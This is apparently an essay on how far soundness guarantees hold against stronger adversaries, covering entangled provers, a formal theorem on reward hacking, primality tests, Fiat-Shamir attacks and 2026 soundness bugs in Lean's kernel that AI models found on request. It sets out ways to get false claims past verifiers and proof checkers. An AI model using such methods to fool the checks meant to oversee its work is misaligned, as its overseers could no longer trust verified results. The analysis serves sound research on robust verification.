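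The verifier handles only one line and two one-bit answers, so the method can work on a graph far too large to write out. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two provers who can't communicate can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in NEXP, a result written MIP = NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can take exponential time to check, such as whether three colours are enough for a graph that has exponentially many points but is described by a small circuit.

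Provers who can talk freely amount to a single prover, and a single prover can establish only claims in PSPACE. If every two-prover system stayed sound when its provers talked, NEXP would equal PSPACE, but complexity theorists believe NEXP is much larger.

Much of the work on multi-prover interactive proofs dates from before the mid-1990s, and few of the theorists doing it knew about quantum information. Cleve and colleagues observe that these early analyses allowed the provers unlimited computing power but usually made the "implicit assumption" that the provers used only classical strategies. They then give two natural proof systems that are sound under this assumption but unsound when the provers can share entanglement.

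One of them uses a three-by-three grid of bits, with an even number of 1s in every row and an odd number in every column. No such grid exists, because the rows would make the total number of 1s even and the columns would make it odd. A logical formula with 24 clauses, each about three of the bits, expresses the same constraints, so it has no solution. To test whether the formula has a solution, the verifier sends Alice a clause and Bob one of the bits in it. Alice must give values that satisfy the clause, and Bob's value must match hers. Without entanglement, the provers fail on at least one of the 72 possible pairs of questions, so enough repetition exposes them. Entangled provers pass every time, so the soundness error is 1 and repetition doesn't reduce it.

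This is the best evidence for the view. The older theorems were correct about the provers they described. But someone who built one of these systems and assumed that "computationally unbounded" covered every adversary could have lost to one that needed no more computing power than the theorem allowed.

Theorists had to prove soundness again for the new adversary. Ito and Vidick's *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* (2012) showed that every problem in NEXP still has a multi-prover interactive proof that is sound when the provers share entanglement. Entanglement also helps the verifier. *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) explains that more capable provers let the verifier set harder tasks. Honest provers can use entanglement too, so a verifier can require correlations that only entangled provers could produce.

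Ji and colleagues showed that entangled provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in RE, the class of problems for which a computer can confirm every "yes" answer in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". RE includes the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve in general. They convert any program into a game that entangled provers can win with certainty if the program stops, but with probability at most 1/2, whatever their strategy, if it never stops.

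The original proof of this theorem, MIP\* = RE, relied on a test whose analysis turned out to contain a gap, so the team substituted a weaker test. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write a Lean proof that the weaker test is sound against entangled provers. Their work corrected two conditions in the published theorem. Thomas Vidick has since completed a machine-checked proof of the whole result.

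| What the provers can do | Best chance of winning CHSH | Problems the verifier can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk to each other | 100% | PSPACE |
| Neither talk nor share entanglement | 75% | NEXP |
| Share entanglement but not talk | about 85% | RE |

If the provers in a proof system for the halting problem find a way to communicate, soundness fails. If they lose their entanglement, soundness survives because they have fewer strategies, but completeness can fail because honest provers may no longer be able to convince the verifier.

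The result depends on the mathematical model of entanglement. In the standard model, each prover measures a separate system. A more general model lets both provers measure the same system and requires only that the order of their measurements make no difference. Lin (2025) proved in *MIPco=coRE* that the second model changes the class from RE to coRE, whose problems have "no" answers that a computer can confirm. A game that separates the models exists, but Lin notes that its question and answer sets have around 10²⁰ elements, far too many for an experiment.

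Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. Distance can keep the players from talking, since no signal travels faster than light, and *Beware of Greeks bearing entanglement?* (2022) notes that physicists have played CHSH with the players too far apart to communicate. But the players can still share entangled particles before they separate.

The verifier may also connect the provers by accident. *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) points out that if the verifier uses one prover's reply to compute its question to the other, it can give them a link that the rules forbid. The paper doesn't identify an unsound protocol, but it argues that the existing soundness proofs did not account for this possibility. *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) describes a remedy in which the verifier computes its messages to each prover only from what that prover has sent.

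### The unhackability theorem

The formal result closest to adversary-relativity is about reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Designers often can't write down the reward they care about, so they use a proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when increasing the proxy reward can lower the true one.

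A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total rewards that it earns on average under two reward functions. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable over a set of policies if no move from one policy in the set to another raises one reward and lowers the other. The theorem is that two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies in a finite environment only if one gives every policy the same total or both rank all the policies in the same order. A proxy that differs from the true reward in any interesting way is therefore hackable.

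The paper's cleaning robot shows how randomness can make a pair of rewards hackable. The true reward is 1 for each room the robot cleans, out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy omits the kitchen. If each policy fixes in advance which rooms the robot cleans, the pair is unhackable. If policies can also leave that to chance, the pair is hackable. A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns an average of 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

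In general, the average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. One can picture the policies as points in a solid region, and each reward as a slope across it. Unless both slopes rise in the same direction, some small step goes up one and down the other. A finite set of policies has gaps where that step would land, and Skalse and colleagues prove that such a set always allows an unhackable pair of rewards that is neither constant nor equivalent, provided its policies don't all behave alike. Whether a proxy is safe depends on which policies the optimiser can choose from, much as adversary-relativity would predict.

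*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues themselves call it arguably too strict, because it counts behaviour that an optimiser would hardly ever find, and they add that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable, but only on a set of two policies.

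A verifier that asks questions fits this setting badly. If its acceptance is the proxy reward, then in one round of the graph protocol with a false claim, either reply is accepted with probability 1/2, so the reward is constant. The theorem exempts constant rewards, and Skalse and colleagues set them aside as relatively uninteresting, but a reward that is constant for liars is very useful to a verifier. The reward is constant only if the prover can't see the verifier's coin. In their framework, a policy can respond to the whole state that determines the reward, so if that state included the coin, "all policies" would include policies that respond to the coin.

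Now suppose the prover chooses its claim, and the true reward is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. One prover makes a true claim but deliberately names the wrong graph in every round, so the verifier always rejects it. Another makes a false claim, guesses, and passes all 20 rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰. The proxy ranks the second prover higher, so the pair of rewards is hackable even though the protocol is sound. Unhackability requires acceptance to rank every two provers correctly, whereas soundness only requires a limit on how often false claims pass. The theorem is therefore good evidence about rewards that have to rank all behaviour, but it doesn't apply to that limit.

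### The message channel

Defenders of a real exception reply to the two-prover results that those systems depend on what the provers share and do out of the verifier's sight, but a single prover has no partner. A single prover may have a quantum computer or a thousand advisers, but these only help it choose its next message. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) also records that quantum interactive proofs with one prover can establish exactly the same class of claims as classical ones.

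With one prover, then, the only limit left is the message channel. The prover can affect the verifier only by sending messages, and it learns the verifier's coin tosses only when the protocol reveals them. This limit is part of the set-up and doesn't restrict how well the prover can optimise.

Opponents can accept all this and still point out that somebody has to build the channel and keep it closed. A more capable adversary may be better at finding a leak or attacking the verifier. Theorists can also change the channel on purpose, for instance by letting the verifier return a prover to an earlier state or setting two provers against each other, and each change needs its own theorem.

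Defenders of the exception therefore have to concede the access reading. "Every prover" doesn't mean every adversary, and with several provers the phrase relied on an assumption that experts generally overlooked until they considered entanglement. Critics of the exception have to concede that the strength reading fails for a single prover. A prover that can only exchange messages gains nothing from additional strength, so the need for a closed channel doesn't imply that a strong enough optimiser will eventually get false claims accepted.

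The access reading is also a weaker claim than the slogan "robust only against some adversaries" suggests. It would hold even if every limit on access were easy to enforce, so it gives no reason by itself to distrust a particular proof. Whether there is such a reason depends on which limits the proof needs. In the graph protocol, the verifier has to keep one coin toss secret for one round, but a verifier that relies on the absence of entanglement has to know what two provers did before the protocol began.

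## The view that the guarantee is real but covers only part of the evidence

Suppose a bank needs a large prime number for its encryption keys, and a supplier offers a number n that it claims is prime. The bank runs the Miller–Rabin test, which picks random bases (numbers below n) and does a quick calculation with each. A prime passes with every base. If n is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers, it fails with at least three-quarters of the bases, so the probability that it passes with k random bases is at most 4⁻ᵏ. This bound holds however the supplier found n. The test is about the simplest interactive proof, because the prover, here the supplier, sends only n.

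But the bank wants keys that nobody can break, and for that it relies on three things.

- The formal claim says what the bank meant. Some encryption systems need a prime n for which (n − 1)/2 is also prime. The number 23 qualifies, because 11 is prime, but 13 doesn't. If the bank needs such a prime and tests only whether n is prime, it gets a reliable answer to the wrong question.
- The verifier ran as specified. The bank's computer really carried out the test, with bases that the supplier couldn't predict.
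- The protocol is sound.

The soundness theorem bounds only the protocol's error, so on the middle view the exception covers only that part of the evidence. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026), a short essay on using Lean to oversee AI, comes close to this position. Miranda wants the verifier to check the answer and a human to check the question, and suspects that people may be unable to outsource deciding what to ask.

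### Adding up the ways to be wrong

Let c be the probability that the formal claim isn't what the person meant, v the probability that the verifier doesn't run as specified, and ε the soundness error. If the true answer to the person's question is no, the probability that the proof convinces them of a yes is at most

c + v + ε.

This holds even if the failures tend to happen together. With 20 bases, ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Suppose, for illustration, that v is zero and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone mis-stated the claim. The total is then 1 per cent plus about a trillionth. Using 40 bases would remove nearly all of that trillionth, but reducing the chance of a mis-statement to 0.9 per cent would lower the total by about a billion times as much.

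Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, did a similar sum for the Miller–Rabin test, with an estimate of v based on hardware faults. Google's data on memory errors imply that any given bit in a 4-gigabyte memory module flips with probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ per second. Gunn and colleagues assumed that the test program contains at least one bit that, if flipped, makes it accept every composite number. This is plausible, because in a simple primality program that they compiled, the instructions for returning the two verdicts differ by a single bit. Over a month, the probability p of such a flip reaches 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, and the probability of accepting a composite number is

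4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p.

A common target is 2⁻¹²⁸, which takes 64 bases. But the two terms are already about equal at 21 bases, and the other 43 hardly lower the total, which stays more than 2⁸⁰ times the target. Babai and Moran's comparison with hardware failures therefore also shows that improving the test beyond some point is a waste of effort.

This fault is easy to fix. Gunn and colleagues calculate that memory with strong error correction brings the total almost back to 2⁻¹²⁸. So v can be tiny, but only if someone reduces it separately, because extra rounds don't.

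An adversary will target the largest term, and may succeed much more often than the average risk would imply. If 10 of a bank's 1,000 formal claims are mis-stated, the average risk is 1 per cent, but a prover that can spot those ten and choose which claims to exploit may succeed every time. The soundness error doesn't have this weakness, because it holds even for the worst claim a prover can find.

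Reported faults in working systems fit this view. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities in implementations of SNARKs, the short non-interactive arguments used on blockchains. They found that developers often leave out a constraint when they translate a claim into equations. To prove that X is not zero, for example, a prover can supply a number H for the verifier to check that X × H = 1, which is impossible if X is zero. If the developer's program computes H but omits the equation, the verifier still accepts honest proofs, so nobody notices the mistake. But a dishonest prover can then convince the verifier that X is not zero when it is.

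A list of vulnerabilities doesn't give a failure rate. A missing equation would do just as much damage in a statistically sound system as in a SNARK, which is only computationally sound, and exploiting one takes no unusual computing power. Some of the other flaws were in the proof systems themselves. Chaliasos and colleagues trace one, known as Frozen Heart, to incomplete descriptions in the original papers, which led programmers to build something other than what the designers intended.

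### A false premise and a stronger adversary

One can object that every theorem has premises. Pythagoras' theorem applies only to right-angled triangles, yet nobody concludes that it covers only part of the evidence about triangles. The geography test has a premise too, that the pupils haven't memorised the question bank. If theorems and exams both depend on premises, listing those of a soundness theorem seems to show nothing about how it differs from an exam.

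The difference lies in what it takes to make the guarantee fail. In a primality test, for example, a verifier can run the same calculation with fixed or random bases. At least half of the bases expose a composite number in the Solovay–Strassen test, compared with at least three-quarters in Miller–Rabin. The number 1729, which is 7 × 13 × 19, passes Solovay–Strassen with 648 of the 1,728 bases below it, including 2, 3 and 5. A verifier that always uses those three bases will therefore accept 1729 as prime every time, while one that draws three bases at random will accept it with probability 0.375³, or about 5 per cent.

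Alcantarilla Sánchez, Cottaar and colleagues (2026), in *Ours Goes to 211*, show how far search can get against fixed bases. They started from a list of Carmichael numbers up to 10²⁴ (a rare kind of composite number that includes 1729), discarded those with small factors, and multiplied promising ones together. Their best result is a composite number that passes the Solovay–Strassen test for each of the first 47 primes, from 2 to 211. More search was enough to defeat 47 fixed bases, which might have looked safe because most composite numbers fail after a few.

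With 47 random bases, this number passes with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁷, about 7 in a thousand trillion, and the same bound holds for every other odd composite number. The proof again works by counting. A base is a liar if the composite number passes with it, and a witness if the number fails. Every odd composite number has at least one witness w. Multiplying a liar by w gives another witness, and different liars give different witnesses, so there are at least as many witnesses as liars. At most half the bases are therefore liars for any odd composite number, and no amount of searching will find an exception.

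A stronger adversary is therefore enough to defeat fixed bases, while random bases fail only when a premise is false, such as when the supplier learned the bases before choosing n. A learned judge is like fixed bases, since increasing N was enough to mislead the judge in the best-of-N experiment.

A critic could reply that the learned judge has a premise too, namely that it scores every answer correctly, including any that an optimiser might find. If so, the extra search merely revealed that the premise had always been false. That is true, but the premise is of little use, because checking it would require searching for bad answers at least as well as the optimiser eventually will. The bank's premise, that the bases are random and secret until n is fixed, doesn't depend on how well the supplier can search. The bank can check it by inspecting its program and its source of randomness before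 the supplier sends anything, and it needn't repeat the inspection if the supplier buys a faster computer.

This reply has limits. If the supplier wrote the formal claim or part of the verifier's software, it has already had a chance to influence the premises. The bank's inspection is then ordinary evidence, and a more skilful supplier might get a flaw past it. The bases also have to stay secret until n is fixed, which an inspection the day before can't ensure. The middle view is consistent with these limits. The theorem replaces an open-ended question about everything a prover might think of with a short list of questions about the verifier and the claim, some of which may still be hard.

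### Whom the proof convinces

The bank's staff may know that the bases were fresh, but an auditor who reads the log a year later has to take their word for it. Philosophers have debated a version of this problem since the late 1990s, in discussions of what mathematicians should accept as proof.

Don Fallis argued in a 1997 article that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs such as the Miller–Rabin test. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a 1998 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he was inclined to think that results confirmed by such tests should be publishable in the *Annals of Mathematics*. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), he argued that a concern for reliability can't explain why mathematicians reject these proofs. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in Kempe's deductive "proof" that four colours are enough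 for any map. A random test may need so few calculations that it is more reliable than a slow deductive one, such as trying every possible divisor. In the terms used above, a deductive proof has ε = 0, but its v may be much larger than 2⁻⁴⁰. *Should Mathematicians Play Dice?* allows that implementation errors may make a random test more reliable than a deductive one, but still defends mathematicians who insist on deduction.

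Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, conceded Fallis's points and proposed a different reason. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Probabilistic proofs are not transferable. An author could publish a hundred bases with which the composite number 1729 passes the Solovay–Strassen primality test, and a reader could confirm every calculation. But the reader couldn't tell from the proof whether the author drew the bases at random or picked them because 1729 passes with them.

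Easwaran also considered having everyone use one standard list of bases, perhaps taken from the digits of π. But an author who can choose the number could then search for a composite that passes the primality test for every base on the list. Alcantarilla Sánchez and colleagues did essentially this when they found a composite that passes for the first 47 primes.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replied that readers who distrust the author's bases can draw their own. On Jackson's account, the mathematical content is the claim and a recipe for checking it, and which bases the author used is a matter of history. Easwaran had objected that a reader who repeats the test gets a different proof from the author's. Jackson answered that ordinary proofs don't meet this standard either, since a reader who comes across "3/10 < 4/13" may cross-multiply or compare decimals, and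 the author doesn't care which. Jackson seems to have the better argument about primality, although Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, acknowledged that Easwaran had found a gap in the original argument, which considered only the goals of individual mathematicians.

Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, raises an objection that applies even to the person who ran the test. Imagine an urn in which either every ball is white or more than three-quarters are black. Someone draws many balls, replacing each one, and all are white. If they now know that every ball is white, they also know that the next ball won't be black. But most epistemologists deny that anyone can know this from the odds alone, just as they deny that anyone can know from the odds alone that their lottery ticket will lose. Hamami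 concludes that a probabilistic proof doesn't give mathematical knowledge. Even if that is right, the soundness bound still holds, and a bank choosing a prime can act on good odds without settling whether it knows the number is prime.

Jackson's reply works for primality because a reader can repeat the test alone. In most interactive proofs, the reader would also need the prover. Anyone can forge a record of 20 rounds of the graph protocol, with every answer right, for two graphs that are in fact isomorphic. In each round, the forger tosses a coin to choose a graph, shuffles that graph and writes down the coin's result as the prover's reply. In the sum-check example, the forger can choose the draw of 7 first and then the line 33X + 87 to suit it, so that every check in the record passes. A transcript therefore convinces only someone who knows that the coins were fresh and that the prover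 answered without knowing them in advance.

A deductive proof avoids this problem because its author has tried to answer the reader's questions in advance. M-Phi's *Deductive proofs* (2012) connects Easwaran's transferability with the idea that such a proof has a "built-in opponent". In an interactive proof, the opponent is a separate party, and a reader who wasn't present has to trust that party.

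Designers can make some records convincing to strangers. If the verifier's coins are public, as in the sum-check protocol, the prover can compute each draw itself by hashing the conversation so far, and any reader can recompute it. Many SNARKs work this way. But, as with Flock, the prover can then try different opening messages until it gets a lucky draw, much as an author can search for a number that suits a standard list of bases. In the worked example with 101 field elements, a lying prover would need about 34 attempts on average. A larger field only makes the search longer, so a proof made convincing to strangers this way becomes an argument.

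Checking a proof by machine involves no random coin flips, but accepting the result still requires trust. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, many of them with Lean code. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay for Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman doesn't claim to know that a result is true before studying it and being personally convinced.

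A reader who distrusts OpenAI can run the checker on the same file, so the prover's honesty doesn't matter. But the reader still has to trust the checker and the translation into Lean. Lean has had a soundness bug, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written one.

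## Whether the verifier can be trusted to run as specified

When a verifier doesn't run as specified, how much protection remains depends on what has gone wrong. In the graph protocol, a prover that sees every coin before replying can pass all 20 rounds with a false claim, but a partial leak may do much less damage. Suppose the prover has a 10 per cent chance of seeing each coin, independently of the others. With a false claim, it passes each round with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.55. Its chance of passing all 20 rounds is then about 6 in a million, compared with 1 in a million when nothing leaks, and four more rounds are enough to make up the difference. If there is instead a 10 per cent chance that the prover has broken into the verifier's computer and can see every coin, a false claim passes at least 10 per cent of the time, however many rounds are run.

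Coins can also be too predictable. In the sum-check example over the field of 101 elements, the best liar succeeds just under 3 per cent of the time. If a faulty random number generator produces only ten of the 101 values, and the prover knows which ten, the prover can make its line cross the honest line at one of them. Its chance of success rises to 1 in 10 per round, and to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, over three rounds. No one could detect the fault from the record of a single run.

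### Coins that the prover may see

The graph protocol needs a secret coin, but another protocol proves the same claim without one. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that every interactive proof with secret coins has a counterpart, only two messages longer, in which the verifier announces its coins as soon as it tosses them.

In their method, the prover shows how many graphs there are instead of identifying which graph the verifier picked. Let G₀ again be four points in a row and G₁ a star with three arms. Relabelling the row produces 12 different graphs, and relabelling the star produces 4. To even out these numbers, the method pairs each graph with every relabelling that leaves it unchanged and counts the pairs. A row has two such relabellings, since it can be left alone or reversed, and a star has six, since its three outer points can trade places freely. The row and the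 star therefore contribute 24 pairs each (12 × 2 and 4 × 6), which makes 48 in total. If both graphs were rows, they would produce the same 12 graphs and only 24 pairs. The prover has to show that there are 48 pairs and not 24.

For two graphs of 30 points, the larger collection would have about 5 × 10³² pairs, which is too many for the verifier to list, so it estimates the size by sampling.

1. The verifier announces a random hash function, which assigns each possible pair to one of 100 slots, and a randomly chosen slot.
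2. The prover replies with a pair from the collection that falls in that slot, if there is one, and a relabelling that turns G₀ or G₁ into the graph in the pair.
3. The verifier checks the relabellings and the slot.

With 48 pairs, the probability that the chosen slot contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38 per cent. With 24 pairs, it is about 21 per cent. Over 1,000 repetitions, a prover with a true claim succeeds about 383 times on average, and one with a false claim at most about 214 times. A verifier that requires 300 successes will accept a false claim with probability below one in a hundred million.

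The prover gains nothing from knowing the hash function and the slot, because knowing them doesn't put a pair in an empty slot. But the verifier must choose them after the two graphs are fixed. A prover that knew them earlier could look for isomorphic graphs whose pairs land in the right slots. The sum-check protocol has a similar requirement.

Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem therefore replaces a requirement of secrecy with one of timing. In the original graph protocol, the verifier tosses its coin before the prover works out its answer, so a spy could discover the result in time to help the prover. A verifier with public coins can wait to toss them until the prover has committed itself, so there is no result to discover before then.

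### Verifiers that a prover can reset

Waiting doesn't help if the prover can make the verifier use the same coins again. Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Yehuda Lindell studied this danger in 2001. It could arise with a smart card that returns to the same internal state whenever someone cuts its power, or with a virtual machine restored from a saved copy.

In the sum-check example, the prover needs only one reset to cheat. It sends any line that passes the first check, sees that the verifier draws 7, and resets the verifier. It then sends the line 33X + 87, which meets the honest line at 7, and answers honestly from there. In the graph protocol, the prover guesses until the verifier rejects, resets the verifier, repeats the answers that passed, and changes the one that failed. It gets through 20 rounds with at most 20 resets. If the verifier used fresh coins on each attempt,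 the prover would need about a million attempts on average. Neither attack requires much computing power.

The simplest remedy is to draw new coins after every restart, but some devices have no source of randomness that would still work after being restarted. Barak and colleagues instead give the verifier a secret key and a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks the key and can't do an enormous amount of computing. The verifier applies the function to the conversation so far to get its coins. When the prover changes its message, the coins change too, so knowing the old ones doesn't help the prover.

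This solution has two weaknesses. A prover with unlimited computing power could work out the key from the coins it sees, so the protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Each reset also still gives the prover another attempt, so the method suits protocols with a small, fixed number of rounds. Suppose a public-coin protocol has 20 rounds and a cheating prover passes each with probability 1/2. If the prover can return to any earlier point, it can retry each round until it passes, which takes about two tries per round, or 40 in all.

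### Replacing the coins with a hash

Many working systems let the prover retry without limit by design. They use a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986, in which the prover computes the verifier's draws by hashing the conversation so far. Many SNARKs are based on this method.

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) illustrates it with a student who has 100 homework answers to show to an auditorium. The student publishes a hash of every answer, which makes it hard to change an answer later, and further hashing selects the ten answers the audience will check.

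If half the answers are wrong, the chance that ten drawn at random are all correct is about 1 in 1,700. If a professor drew the ten numbers from a hat, the student would get only one attempt. At home, the student can replace one wrong answer with another, hash everything again and see which ten numbers come up. After about 1,700 tries, on average, all ten will correspond to correct answers, and the audience will see only that attempt.

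A soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is excellent in a conversation, but here a liar needs about 2⁴⁰ attempts to succeed. A machine making a billion attempts a second would finish in about 18 minutes. Designers therefore aim to require something like 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take the same machine about 10²² years. A small error for the whole conversation isn't enough by itself, because a prover might retry one round at a time, as in the 20-round example.

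No choice of parameters restores statistical soundness in general. If a cheating prover has 2⁵⁰ possible opening messages and each has a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of producing a challenge it can answer, the chance that none of them works is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, so a prover with unlimited computing power will almost certainly find one that does. *Fiat-Shamir for Proofs Lacks a Proof* (2022) analyses a simple version of this search, in which the prover must find a message whose hash equals one particular challenge. If the hash function is perfectly random and the challenges are long enough, a prover limited to polynomial time has a negligible chance of success.

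Real hash functions are not perfectly random, because they are short public programs. According to Quanta Magazine, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that Fiat and Shamir's method is secure if one assumes the hash function is perfectly random. In the early 2000s, other researchers built protocols for which the method failed with every real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail, and most programmers weren't worried.

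In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the same thing could happen to a protocol that companies actually use. The protocol proves that a program produced a certain output, and its interactive version is built on sum-check. In the non-interactive version, the program can itself compute the hash function that generates the challenges, so it can predict them. They showed that a prover could exploit this to get a false statement certified, whichever hash function the system used. The interactive version doesn't have this weakness, because the verifier chooses its challenges at random and no program can compute them in advance.

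This weakness differs from the one that retries exploit. A target of 2¹²⁸ attempts doesn't protect against it, because the prover doesn't have to search. Replacing the coins with a hash exposes the system to stronger provers and also gives every prover something that the soundness theorem assumed it wouldn't have.

Experts disagree about the practical danger. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, describes the situations in which the attack works as "highly contrived", although the result rules out a general proof that the method is secure. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that ordinary implementation bugs were the greater near-term worry, because people are unlikely to choose the kind of program the attack needs. Ran Canetti thought an attacker might hide the necessary code in a complex program, and Eylon Yogev believed the attack could be used to steal money.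 Much of this disagreement is about who chooses the program. A user who writes a simple program and reads it has little to fear, but a service that certifies strangers' programs can't assume it is safe.

The company whose system the researchers had attacked quickly patched it. Yogev and Gal Arnon proposed a more general defence, which requires the program to be less complex than the hash function so that it can't compute the challenges. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, then extended the attack to systems that first run a program to generate the statement they will prove. Fenzi also proved that such a system is secure if the underlying protocol is secure and the system derives its first challenge from the finished statement instead of the program that generates it. The prover must then commit to the claim before the challenge exists, as with public coins.

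### Proof checkers in 2026

Proof assistants avoid these difficulties because they don't need random coins. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. If the logic is consistent and the kernel implements it correctly, no false statement can pass, so the soundness error is zero. A proof assistant is the simplest example of a checker meant to withstand any prover, and the main question is whether the kernel does what its designers intended.

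Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to trick the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For suspect proofs, it recommends a separate tool, comparator, which checks that a file proves the stated theorem.

*Lean4Lean*, which describes a project to verify a Lean checker, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, an earlier version, during its entire release history. Other proof assistants have had such bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and several in Rocq, formerly called Coq.

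Then AI models became good at finding such bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) reports a short spike of discoveries in the summer of 2026 in Lean's kernel, other checkers for Lean and other proof assistants. On 22 July, Lean issued a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean 2026). A hostile program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat.

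A more serious case followed three days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

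The disproof was invalid. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it relied on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel omitted a check that nanoda performed, and the old copy of nanoda omitted a different one. Nanoda's bug had been public and fixed for a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

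Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for more bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. Lean's 10 August release notes list fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external kernel. In September, Lean fixed three more soundness issues that AI-based testing had revealed.

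Some failures don't involve the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few meaningless lines that Lean marked as a checked proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function for splitting text, and the company found it while experimenting with GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. Lean lets a proof settle some steps by running compiled code, so anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust the compiler and its libraries as well as the kernel.

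In all these cases, people were looking for bugs or had asked a model to. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that no AI agent Breitner had seen had yet tried to exploit a bug in Lean without an explicit request, though some publicity stunts made it look that way. This is only one developer's experience, but Breitner works on exactly this problem, so it is some reason to think that the AI-written proofs now in circulation aren't covert attacks on the kernel. Still, a checker that is supposed to withstand every prover shouldn't depend on provers choosing not to attack it.

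These events seem to support the strength reading of adversary-relativity. The kernel held up for years, then failed several times within a few months once more capable systems began to search it. An unverified kernel resembles a learned judge in that nobody knows what a stronger search will find. But a kernel has an exact specification, so when someone finds a bug, everyone can agree that it is one, and the developers can remove it without making the kernel worse at accepting valid proofs. A kernel can also be proved to have no such bugs left, which isn't possible for a judge that has to decide whether an essay is good.

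### Several independent kernels

One defence is to check every proof with more than one kernel. If each kernel independently has a 10 per cent chance of having an exploitable hole, the chance that two kernels both have one is 1 per cent, and the chance that five all do is 1 in 100,000. The attacker also needs a single file that works against all of them. The Collatz disproof shows that this is possible with two kernels and two quite different bugs.

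However, the chances may not be independent. De Moura notes that lean4lean, a third checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. All Lean kernels also implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic would affect them all.

Paulson is sceptical of the whole approach. Two days before de Moura's account appeared, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the Collatz disproof, so the backup failed along with the kernel.

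De Moura's account weakens this objection. Nanoda caught all the further mistakes that Selsam's AI system found, and an up-to-date copy would have rejected the Collatz disproof. These cases come from a deliberate search for bugs, whereas Paulson asked for a false theorem that someone had believed. But an attacker would also search deliberately, so the cases are good evidence of how much an independent kernel would help. They also show that users have to keep every kernel up to date, since attackers can learn from a published fix where older copies are weak.

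Paulson's preferred remedy is to make kernels smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definition, and the July bug was in one of them. In proof assistants such as HOL Light, developers construct these definitions from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Paulson admits that this is laborious. Lean's developers seem to accept part of his argument, since they have begun to simplify the kernel's logic.

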